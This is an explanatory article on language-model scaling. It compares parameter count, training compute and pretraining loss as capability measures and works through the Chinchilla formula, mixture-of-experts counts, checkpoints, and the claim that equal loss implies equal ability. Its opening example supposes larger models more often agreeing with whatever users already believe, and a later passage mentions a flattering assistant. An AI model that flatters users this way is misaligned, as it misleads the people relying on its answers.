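# Pretraining loss, parameter count and compute as measures of language model capability

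## What parameter count, training compute and pretraining loss measure

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one by pretraining, which means running the network over a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the piece that actually comes next. Many properties of these models change in regular ways as developers enlarge them and train them for longer, and the curves fitted to these changes are called scaling laws. Most studies plot these properties against the number of weights (parameter count) or the amount of arithmetic used in training (training compute). Some researchers prefer to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text like the text it was trained on.

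A study might test five models from one developer and find that the larger ones more often agree with whatever the user already believes. If the developer trained all five on the same text, the largest model also took the most compute and very probably has the lowest loss. The behavior then becomes more common as parameter count and compute rise and loss falls, so the results can't show which measure it tracks most closely. A sixth model, from another developer, might be smaller than the rest but trained for much longer. It would rank as the weakest by parameter count, but might rank in the middle by compute and among the strongest by loss.

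### Loss and perplexity

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", for example, each word and the year might be one token. After "The", a model might give probability 0.1 to "bridge", then 0.25 to "opened", 0.8 to "in" and 0.5 to "1932". The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 2.30, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. The average is 1.15 nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Pretraining loss is this average over a very large sample of text.

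Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, here e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of 10.4.

No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero, because such text is not fully predictable. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives the lowest possible loss as the entropy rate of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a perfect predictor.

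### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameter count, N, is the number of trained weights, but researchers count it differently. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included them. The choice hardly matters for a large model. The table holds less than half a percent of the weights in Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, but more than a third in their 44-million-parameter model, so the convention can change the shape of a curve that starts from small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two conventions. The choice seems to matter less with careful tuning. Lourie, Cho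 and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting on models from 4 million parameters upward and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

Training tokens, D, is the number of tokens a model processes in training. It equals the size of the dataset only if the run goes through the dataset once. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only three quarters of the book data.

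Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the run. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues therefore reckon about six operations per parameter per token, and

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked this shortcut against a detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate, which is close enough for the comparisons that follow.

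### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as many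 tokens.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the second term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052 and the third is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss is in the third term, which comes from training on too little text. To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second term is larger, at 0.083, but its third is only 0.163, so its predicted loss is lower, at 1.94.

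Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, as estimated with the 6ND shortcut. This does not account for the 0.057-nat gap between their predicted losses, because Gopher's predicted loss would still be 1.98 if the same extra compute had been used to train it on 350 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. The gap means that Chinchilla gives the correct token about 6% more probability on geometric average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

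A much smaller model can also match Gopher's loss. With 13 billion parameters, the second term is 0.148, so the third must be 0.155 for the total to equal Gopher's. Solving for D gives about 1.7 trillion tokens. Training this model would take 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³.

This last result depends heavily on the constants, and the original estimates were flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Most of the difference arose because the original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 and because its fitting program stopped before finding the best values, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The table gives the predicted loss under both sets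 of constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fit constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical | 13 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| Hypothetical | 13 billion | 10.4 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.93 | 2.00 |

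Chinchilla stays ahead of Gopher either way, but the result for the 13-billion-parameter model reverses. Under the re-fit, it needs about 10.4 trillion tokens and 1.6 times Gopher's compute to match Gopher's loss. Even just undoing the rounding in the original fit raises the figures from 1.7 to 2.3 trillion tokens and from about 26% to 36% of Gopher's compute. The calculation is fragile because the small model's second term takes up most of the gap between E and Gopher's loss. Under the re-fit, only 0.036 nats remain for the third term, so a slight change in any constant moves the answer by trillions of tokens. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E alone is 0.03. The example is still good evidence that models of very different size and training compute can reach the same loss, but poor evidence about which of them needs less compute.

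The formula is a convenient choice rather than a law of nature, and every row of the table has a parameter count or a token count outside the range of the original experiments. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, prefer a version that combines the parameter and data terms under a shared exponent, and they point out that any fitted law holds only for the distribution of text it was fitted on. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another form. On one large set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to new parameter counts was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. However, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the fitted constants and the well-known advice of about 20 tokens per parameter held whichever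 counts they used.

### What each axis leaves out

Parameter count measures a model's capacity to store what it learns, but not how much of that capacity training has filled. A network has the same parameter count before its first training step, when its output is noise, as after its last. This matters because developers train on different amounts of data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while other developers deliberately go far above 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards.

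Compute measures the resources spent on training. Unlike N, it combines model size and length of training in one number, which makes it the natural measure for anyone planning or paying for a training run. But the same amount of compute can produce models of different quality. At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size that Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule recommended, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model on more text, and the smaller model did better. Results also depend on the quality of the text and the skill of the people running the training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, cite Meta's LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more tokens and better data filtering.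 Lourie and colleagues studied hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the developer fixes before training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, their small models showed no scaling law, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. So N, D and C together still do not determine how good a model is. One response is to use effective compute, which adjusts compute for the training recipe.

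Pretraining loss measures how well the model fits the text after training, so it reflects the effects of a wasteful run or a badly chosen learning rate. Du and colleagues prefer loss to compute because the same compute can lead to different losses, so loss should better reflect what a model has learned. They also use it to look for thresholds, loss values above which performance on a task stays at chance.

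Loss is an average over tokens, so two models can have the same loss even if they differ in which tokens they predict well. Suppose a second model gives the four tokens in the sentence about the bridge probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.125. The product is still 0.01, so the loss is still 1.15. But the first model gives the right year a probability of one half, and the second gives it only one eighth. The loss therefore doesn't show whether a model knows dates. Such differences may cancel out over billions of tokens, but the definition of loss doesn't guarantee it. Loss also depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so researchers who compare models with different tokenizers often convert loss to bits per byte. Nor does loss measure cost, since the two hypothetical models and Gopher can have nearly the same loss but cost very different amounts.

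### Total and active parameters

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Total parameters are all the weights the computer must hold in memory, and active parameters are those used to process any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The N in the training compute estimate 6ND should be the active count, since idle experts do no arithmetic.

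*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) gives formulas for the total and active parameter counts. If a model has 128 experts, 8 of which process each token, and the experts have the proportions the paper recommends, its total count is ten times its active count. Two studies could therefore correctly plot the same model at parameter counts that differ by a factor of ten.

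Studies differ on whether total or active parameter count better tracks the performance of mixture-of-experts models. Liew and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and found that total parameters explained 92.6% of the variation in loss, while active parameters explained 64.1%. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead treats the active count as the relevant size and adds a separate term for the choice of experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a law that includes both counts and the number of tokens. Liew and colleagues' experiments are too small to settle the matter for models the size of Qwen3, and using both counts looks safer than choosing one. A plot against loss avoids this choice, because a mixture-of-experts model has a single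 loss on a given text, like any other model.

### Checkpoints, post-training and dispositions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it trains. All the checkpoints from one run have the same parameter count N, so they fall on a single vertical line in a plot against N. They spread out in a plot against compute or loss, where one run can supply a whole curve. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives about 70 points for a run of 3 trillion tokens.

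A checkpoint differs from a finished model because developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the course of a run, and much of the improvement comes as it falls. Hoffmann and colleagues found that halfway through a long run the loss is higher than in a run planned to end at that point. They think this misled Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Checkpoints can stand in for finished models in a plot of behavior against loss only if behavior depends on a model's current loss and not on how far through the schedule it is. To check this, Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a schedule fitted to its own number of tokens.

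After pretraining, developers post-train the model with instruction tuning on examples of good answers, preference training on judgments about which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on scored tasks. These stages change the weights but not the parameter count N, and the usual 6ND figure for pretraining does not include their compute. They no longer train the model to predict ordinary text. A developer can make a blunt assistant and a flattering one from the same pretrained model, so both have the same pretraining loss.

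That matters most for a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that can write insults may rarely do so. Hoffmann and colleagues generated unprompted text from Gopher and Chinchilla, including 25,000 samples from Chinchilla, and scored it with an automatic toxicity classifier. The mean score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference they call negligible, although Chinchilla had the lower loss and did far better on examinations. Chinchilla could still produce toxic language, according to its documentation, particularly when the prompt was itself toxic.

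## The claim that equal loss means equal ability

The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, predicts that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens reaches about the same loss as Gopher, which is more than twenty times larger. Some researchers claim that two such models would also do equally well on exams, arithmetic and other tasks, as long as they shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. If they are right, a model's size and training compute add no information about its abilities once its loss is known.

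### The exact claim

Take a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture. The claim is that for each task there is a function f such that

performance(N, D) = f(L(N, D)).

The claim is that parameters and training tokens affect performance only by changing the loss. It can be called the sufficiency claim, because statisticians call a number sufficient when it carries all the relevant information in the data behind it. The function relating loss to performance can differ between tasks and can have any shape, including a long flat stretch where models only guess. Du and colleagues make the claim for 12 tasks, on which they say models with the same loss perform the same regardless of size and token count.

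The sufficiency claim is much harder to show than the claim that performance tends to improve as loss falls. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and a higher score on MMLU, which fits the weaker claim but can't test sufficiency, because the two losses differ. If large models always scored three points higher than small models with the same loss, the sufficiency claim would be false, but loss and performance would still correlate very strongly.

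The claim also implies that if the 13-billion-parameter model has the same loss as Gopher, it must get the same score on every task. Developers could then trade parameters for data at the same rate for recalling facts, doing sums and working out what a pronoun refers to. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a problem with many consecutive steps might need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and that answering factual questions from memory might need enough parameters to store the facts. If so, a small model trained for a very long time could match a large one on average loss and still do worse on those tasks.

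### Why it is not trivial

A model's success on a task depends on the probability it gives to the right answer y after the prompt x. Du and colleagues write this as

p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x)),

where ℓ(y|x) is the loss on the answer. This looks like pretraining loss, and it might seem obvious that when one falls the other must fall too. But pretraining loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, and ℓ(y|x) covers a few tokens after one particular prompt. Du and colleagues observed that loss varies between documents. They also point out that a test question may resemble nothing in the corpus. The loss on its answer then depends on how well the model generalizes, and in computer vision very large networks often generalize better than smaller ones even when both fit the training data.

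A model could become far worse at one ability without any visible change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing historical dates. If a model gave half as much probability to the right token in all of these places, its average loss would rise by 0.69/10,000, or about 0.00007 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by roughly 0.02 nats between random seeds, nearly 300 times as much.

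Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on whether the model gives the right option more probability than the wrong ones. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, looked at 12 tasks on which accuracy rises gradually with model size. For most of training, the probabilities of both the right and wrong options rose, because the models were getting better at predicting text in general. The two diverged only near the end of training.

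If equal loss means equal ability, it must be because of how language models learn, since it doesn't follow from the definition of loss. Xia and colleagues propose that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. Loss would then measure how far along this sequence a model has come. A large model would get further, or reach the same point after fewer tokens, but at any given point it would know what a small model would know there.

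### Earlier evidence

Kaplan and colleagues found an early version of the pattern in 2020, although they measured loss on other kinds of text, not performance on tasks. They trained models only on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount and depended almost entirely on the loss on WebText2. To check whether the stage of training mattered, they compared models trained to convergence with one large model at many points during its training. At the same WebText2 loss, the large model and the converged models had about the same loss on the other texts.

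Wei and colleagues were the first of these authors to plot task performance against perplexity. Their paper is about emergent abilities, which they define as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and most of its plots use training compute. In a short passage headed "Another view of emergence", they plot the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla models against compute, parameter count and perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The compute and perplexity plots look similar, which they explain by the close correlation between the two quantities in these models. They expect that this correlation may not last, since a model that looks up documents while it writes could have a low perplexity for its size and compute. They also warn that differences in training data complicate comparisons between model families. They conclude that emergent abilities probably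 depend on many correlated variables, which is nearly the opposite of saying that loss alone determines ability. Their plot shows that loss is a reasonable measure to plot performance against, but gives no reason to prefer it to compute.

Xia and colleagues provided the first direct evidence. They used OPT, a family of models that Meta had trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. They took 147 checkpoints from six model sizes between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and tested them on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two solved examples in each prompt. They then plotted average accuracy against training tokens, training steps, compute and perplexity on held-out text. Larger models were always more accurate at a given number of tokens or steps. Smaller models were more accurate at a given amount of compute,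 except for the 125-million-parameter model. The curves for different sizes largely overlapped only when accuracy was plotted against perplexity.

Xia and colleagues also found exceptions. To find text on which small and large models disagree, they generated passages by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's at each step, and also the other way round. The first procedure produced grammatical sentences that made little sense. Models of different sizes with the same overall perplexity had different perplexities on the passages from both procedures. They conclude that the models' distributions are "not entirely identical" at the same perplexity. These passages are artificial, so the differences may never affect an ordinary task. But the differences rule out the strictest reading of the claim, that two models with the same loss make the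 same predictions everywhere.

Averaging over 74 tasks is a bigger problem for the evidence on tasks. If large models did better than small ones on some tasks at equal perplexity and worse on others, their average scores could still match. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide patterns in individual tasks. They also plotted 18 tasks separately and saw a similar match, but with much more scatter.

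### Du and colleagues' experiments

Du and colleagues designed their study to test the claim and reported the results for each task separately. They trained all their own models on one corpus, with four English tokens for every Chinese one, and used one tokenizer and an architecture similar to that of Meta's LLaMA models. The 12 tasks cover six types of skill in each language. Some are multiple-choice, and others require the model to write an answer.

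For their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They tested the checkpoints from each run and plotted each score against the checkpoint's training loss. In a plot for one task, the points from the three models fell along one curve. They write that a reader could not tell the models apart without the colors marking them.

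They also calculated two correlation coefficients for each task. Spearman's measures how consistently performance rises as loss falls, and Pearson's measures how close the points are to a straight line. A value of −1 is perfect in both cases.

| Type of task | English task | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese task | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions from memory | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
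| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Subject examinations | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| Math word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

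The weaker figures for examinations and math problems are not evidence against sufficiency. On those four tasks, all three models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and a straight line doesn't fit a curve that is flat and then rises.

The second experiment used the 28 smaller models, each with its own learning-rate schedule. They ranged from 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Du and colleagues plotted only the finished models, and the points again fell largely on common curves. But none of these models did much better than chance on the examinations or the math problems, so this experiment tests the claim on only eight of the 12 tasks. The other four include the ones that need several steps of reasoning, where one might expect size to matter most.

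Du and colleagues then looked at other developers' models. For LLaMA, they read the losses of the 7-, 13-, 33- and 65-billion-parameter models, and their scores on six common-sense and question-answering tasks, off the charts in Meta's paper. Most points fell on one trend, but while the 65-billion-parameter model's loss was above 1.8, it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Those points come from the first 10% of its training tokens.

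Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves, so that each plotted value was a running average that lagged behind the true one. Smoothing would explain the exception only if it affected the scores more than the losses, because a lag in the scores makes a fast-improving model look worse at a given loss, while a lag in the loss makes it look better. Nobody outside Meta could check this, because the company had not released the checkpoints.

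Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, allowed a better test. Du and colleagues measured the checkpoints' loss on the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and took their scores on six tasks from the project's official repository. On every task, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. But Pythia is too weak to do better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K, so it can't fill the gap left by the 28 small models.

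### Loss compared with compute

In an appendix, Du and colleagues plot the scores of their three large models against training compute instead of loss. On most tasks the points no longer fall on one curve, which the researchers say proves that loss is the better indicator.

It is good evidence that compute alone doesn't determine performance, because the same compute trains a larger model on fewer tokens. With 10²² operations, the 1.5-billion-parameter model can process about 1.1 trillion tokens and the 6-billion-parameter model about 280 billion, while the 32-billion-parameter model can process only about 52 billion and is still near the start of its training run.

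But this makes compute a weak baseline. People who plot results against compute usually compare finished models, each with a sensible balance of size and data. For such models, compute and loss are closely correlated, as Wei and colleagues found for Gopher and Chinchilla. Du and colleagues also report correlations for loss but not for compute, so it is unclear how much worse compute is. And showing that loss is a better measure than compute doesn't show that loss is enough on its own.

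### What the correlations leave open

The figures in the table support sufficiency less strongly than they appear to, because they are high mostly as a result of loss falling and scores rising almost always during a training run. Training steps, tokens and compute also rise during a run, so any of these measures, like loss, would have a Spearman coefficient near 1 or −1 with performance within one run. Pooling three such runs will still give a high figure if their curves lie fairly close together, even if they never coincide.

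The evidence for sufficiency is therefore the overlap between the curves, which Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues both judged mainly by eye. On a chart where accuracy rises by 50 points, a steady gap of two or three points between sizes is easy to miss. The size of the tests also matters. TriviaQA has 11,313 questions in Du and colleagues' setup, but CLUEWSC has only 508. If two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, their measured scores will differ by no more than about 1.3 points on TriviaQA and 6 points on CLUEWSC in 95% of comparisons. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because both models answer the same questions. Overlapping curves are therefore informative on TriviaQA but could hide a considerable difference on CLUEWSC.

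Later studies have repeated the result with similar evidence. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding the training data at several model scales, and all its runs fall on one curve when accuracy is plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. The evidence is again a visible overlap in the plot, and the accuracy figure is a mean over five tasks. For harder tasks such as GSM8K, where small models score close to zero, the paper replaces accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, and it is less surprising that one loss predicts another. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also finds that training setups with similar loss on the same pretraining data have similar losses on many downstream tests. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that some models with slightly higher pretraining loss did better after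 fine-tuning than models with lower loss.

### Three stronger tests

A direct test of sufficiency is to find pairs of models with the same loss but different sizes and check whether the larger one scores higher. Du and colleagues' second experiment probably contains such pairs. By the Chinchilla formula, their 6-billion-parameter model trained on 33 billion tokens should have about the same loss as a finished model of between 540 million and 1 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. That would make the larger model six to eleven times the size of the smaller one, though this is only a rough estimate because the formula comes from a different corpus. Du and colleagues make an informal version of this comparison when they remark that the points for different models are indistinguishable on TriviaQA near a loss of 2.00, but they don't report the differences or their margins of error.

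Another test uses all the models at once. A researcher fits a regression that predicts performance from loss, then adds the logarithm of parameter count:

performance = f(L) + c × log₁₀ N + error.

If loss is sufficient, c should be zero within its margin of error. Otherwise, c is the number of points that a tenfold increase in size adds at the same loss.

The third test is to fit the curve from loss to performance on some model sizes, then predict a held-out size's scores from its losses alone. Some random error is expected, but predictions that are consistently too low or too high would mean that size affects performance even at equal loss.

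The following numbers are invented. They describe six finished models of two sizes, trained with one recipe.

| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy | Prediction from loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 | 40% | 40.3% |
| 1 billion | 2.2 | 50% | 51.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 60% | 61.9% |
| 10 billion | 2.2 | 53% | 51.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.0 | 63% | 61.9% |
| 10 billion | 1.8 | 73% | 72.7% |

The Pearson correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.992, which is stronger than the correlations Du and colleagues report for nine of their 12 tasks. A straight line fitted to the data misses each of the six results by less than two percentage points. Most people looking at a chart of the results would say the models lie on one curve.

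All three tests show that they don't. There are two equal-loss pairs, at 2.2 and 2.0, and the larger model is three points ahead in both. In the regression on loss alone, every small model falls below the line and every large one above it. With log₁₀ N added, the fit is exact:

accuracy = 160 − 50 × L + 3 × (log₁₀ N − 9).

So c is 3, and a line fitted only to the small models predicts 50%, 60% and 70% for the large ones, which is three percentage points too low each time.

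Accuracy rises by 50 points per nat here, so the larger model performs as if its loss were 0.06 nats lower than it is. That difference can be ignored when placing models roughly on a scale from weak to strong, but it matters when testing whether size has an effect of its own on some behavior, because using loss as the measure of ability would leave part of the effect of size in the results.

With real data, the tests can also mistake a wrong shape for f for an effect of size, because larger models usually have lower losses. If the true curve is steeper than the fitted one, predictions will be too high for the small models at the high-loss end and too low for the large models at the low-loss end, even if loss is sufficient. Comparing sizes over a range of losses that they share helps avoid this problem. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent. Du and colleagues' first experiment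 has nearly 200 checkpoints but only three runs, which is very little for estimating an effect of size. Their 28 separately trained models are far more useful for this.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters to fit an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy for each of 66 tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the curve overpredicted the accuracy of a 150-million-parameter model and underpredicted that of a 1-billion-parameter model, even though the predictions used the models' true losses. This pattern would appear if larger models were more accurate at the same loss, but a badly shaped curve could also produce it. The fit also combined runs on 24 different corpora, so the recipe was not fixed. The result doesn't refute the claim by itself, but it is a reason to run the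 tests on models trained with a single recipe.

Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores. Adding the model's average loss as an input didn't improve the forecasts, but adding the individual probabilities of 256,000 pieces of text did, accounting for about a tenth of the total improvement over the S-shaped curves. So the average omits some useful information about a model's abilities, though apparently not much. Here too the training data varied, and the network may have partly learned to tell from the individual probabilities which corpus a model was trained on.

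### Checkpoints and finished runs

A high learning rate also complicates equal-loss comparisons that use checkpoints. A checkpoint taken while the rate is still high has extra loss, and a common explanation is that large adjustments keep the weights jumping around a good solution without settling into it. If so, part of the checkpoint's loss comes from the weights not having settled, and not from anything the model has yet to learn.

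Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a checkpoint has a loss of 2.10, which would drop to 2.02 if the developer lowered the learning rate and trained it briefly. A smaller model has finished training at 2.10. The smaller model's loss may come from lacking knowledge that the checkpoint already has, while the checkpoint's may come from being slightly unreliable on everything. The checkpoint could do better on a test of rare facts but worse on a test where one mistake ruins the answer, such as a long calculation.

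This especially affects the main experiment, which doesn't separate the effects of size and schedule. By the Chinchilla formula, the 32-billion-parameter model should have reached the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final loss within about the first tenth of its own run. At that loss, the small model has finished training, while the large one is still training at a high learning rate. If size gives a small advantage and an unfinished schedule a small disadvantage, the two could cancel and the curves would overlap anyway. The OPT checkpoints that Xia and colleagues used have the same problem, because all six sizes trained on the same number of tokens. The early points from LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model, which fell below the trend, are consistent with the disadvantage sometimes being larger, but smoothing could also explain them.

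The 28 finished models avoid the problem, which makes them the best evidence for the claim despite their small size. Du and colleagues also plotted these models' intermediate checkpoints and reported the same trend with more scatter. This suggests that any effect of the schedule is modest, but they don't say whether the checkpoints lay above or below the finished models on average. A developer could test for an effect by taking a checkpoint, lowering its learning rate until the loss settles, and comparing the result with a later, unsettled checkpoint from the same run that has the same loss. Both would have the same size, data and architecture, so any consistent difference in their scores would come from the schedule or from the extra training.

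## Emergent abilities defined by a loss threshold

Du and colleagues found that performance on four of their 12 tasks stayed flat while loss was above about 2.2 nats. This led them to redefine emergent abilities by loss instead of model scale.

### Two definitions

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, measuring scale by training compute or parameter count. On short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

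The two figures show that the critical size doesn't depend on the task alone, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance, but GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion do not. The possible explanations they offer include better training data and differences in architecture.

Du and colleagues replace size with loss. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They rescale performance so that random guessing scores 0, and write

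performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

Here η is the loss threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss L falls. Taken literally, both definitions also cover abilities that improve gradually, since any ability whose score starts at chance is absent in some models and present in others. The formula adds a flat stretch where loss keeps falling but performance doesn't change, which makes an emergent ability hard to predict.

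### From a loss threshold to a model size

A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. For models that all train on the same number of tokens, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N₀ and α are fitted constants and L∞ is the loss that ever larger models would approach on that many tokens. The ability appears once L(N) falls to η:

(N₀/N)^α ≤ η − L∞

N₀/N ≤ (η − L∞)^(1/α)

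N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Wei and colleagues note that many developers trained all the models in a family on the same amount of text. In such a family, each loss threshold corresponds to exactly one model size, and a plot of performance against size shows a jump at that size.

The model size required to reach the threshold depends on the number of training tokens, because L∞ does. In the Chinchilla formula, L∞ is E + B/D^β and N₀ is A^(1/α), or about 47 million. With 100 billion tokens, L∞ is 2.03, which is 0.168 below a threshold of 2.2. Raising 0.168 to the power −1/0.34 gives about 189, so the required size is 189 × N₀, or 8.9 billion parameters. With a trillion tokens, L∞ drops to 1.87, the gap widens to 0.331, and 1.2 billion parameters are enough. These figures are only illustrative, because Du and colleagues measured 2.2 on a different corpus with a different tokenizer.

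| Training tokens | Size needed, published constants | Compute (6ND), published constants | Size needed, re-fit constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 6.6 billion |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 2.8 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7 billion |

One laboratory could therefore correctly report that an ability emerges at 9 billion parameters, and another that it emerges at 1.2 billion. With fewer than about 24 billion training tokens, L∞ is above 2.2, so no model of any size would show the ability. The re-fit constants reduce the difference in size between the first and last rows from a factor of seven to a factor of four, but models trained on more tokens still need fewer parameters. Training compute varies by only a factor of 1.6 in this example under the published constants, because the smaller models are trained on more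 tokens.

### The tasks that left chance near 2.2

The four tasks are the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, whose questions have four options, and the math problems in GSM8K and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues find it surprising that the same loss threshold fits all four, given the differences in language, prompt and form of answer. It is a little less surprising because the tasks form two pairs, each with an English and a Chinese version of the same kind of test.

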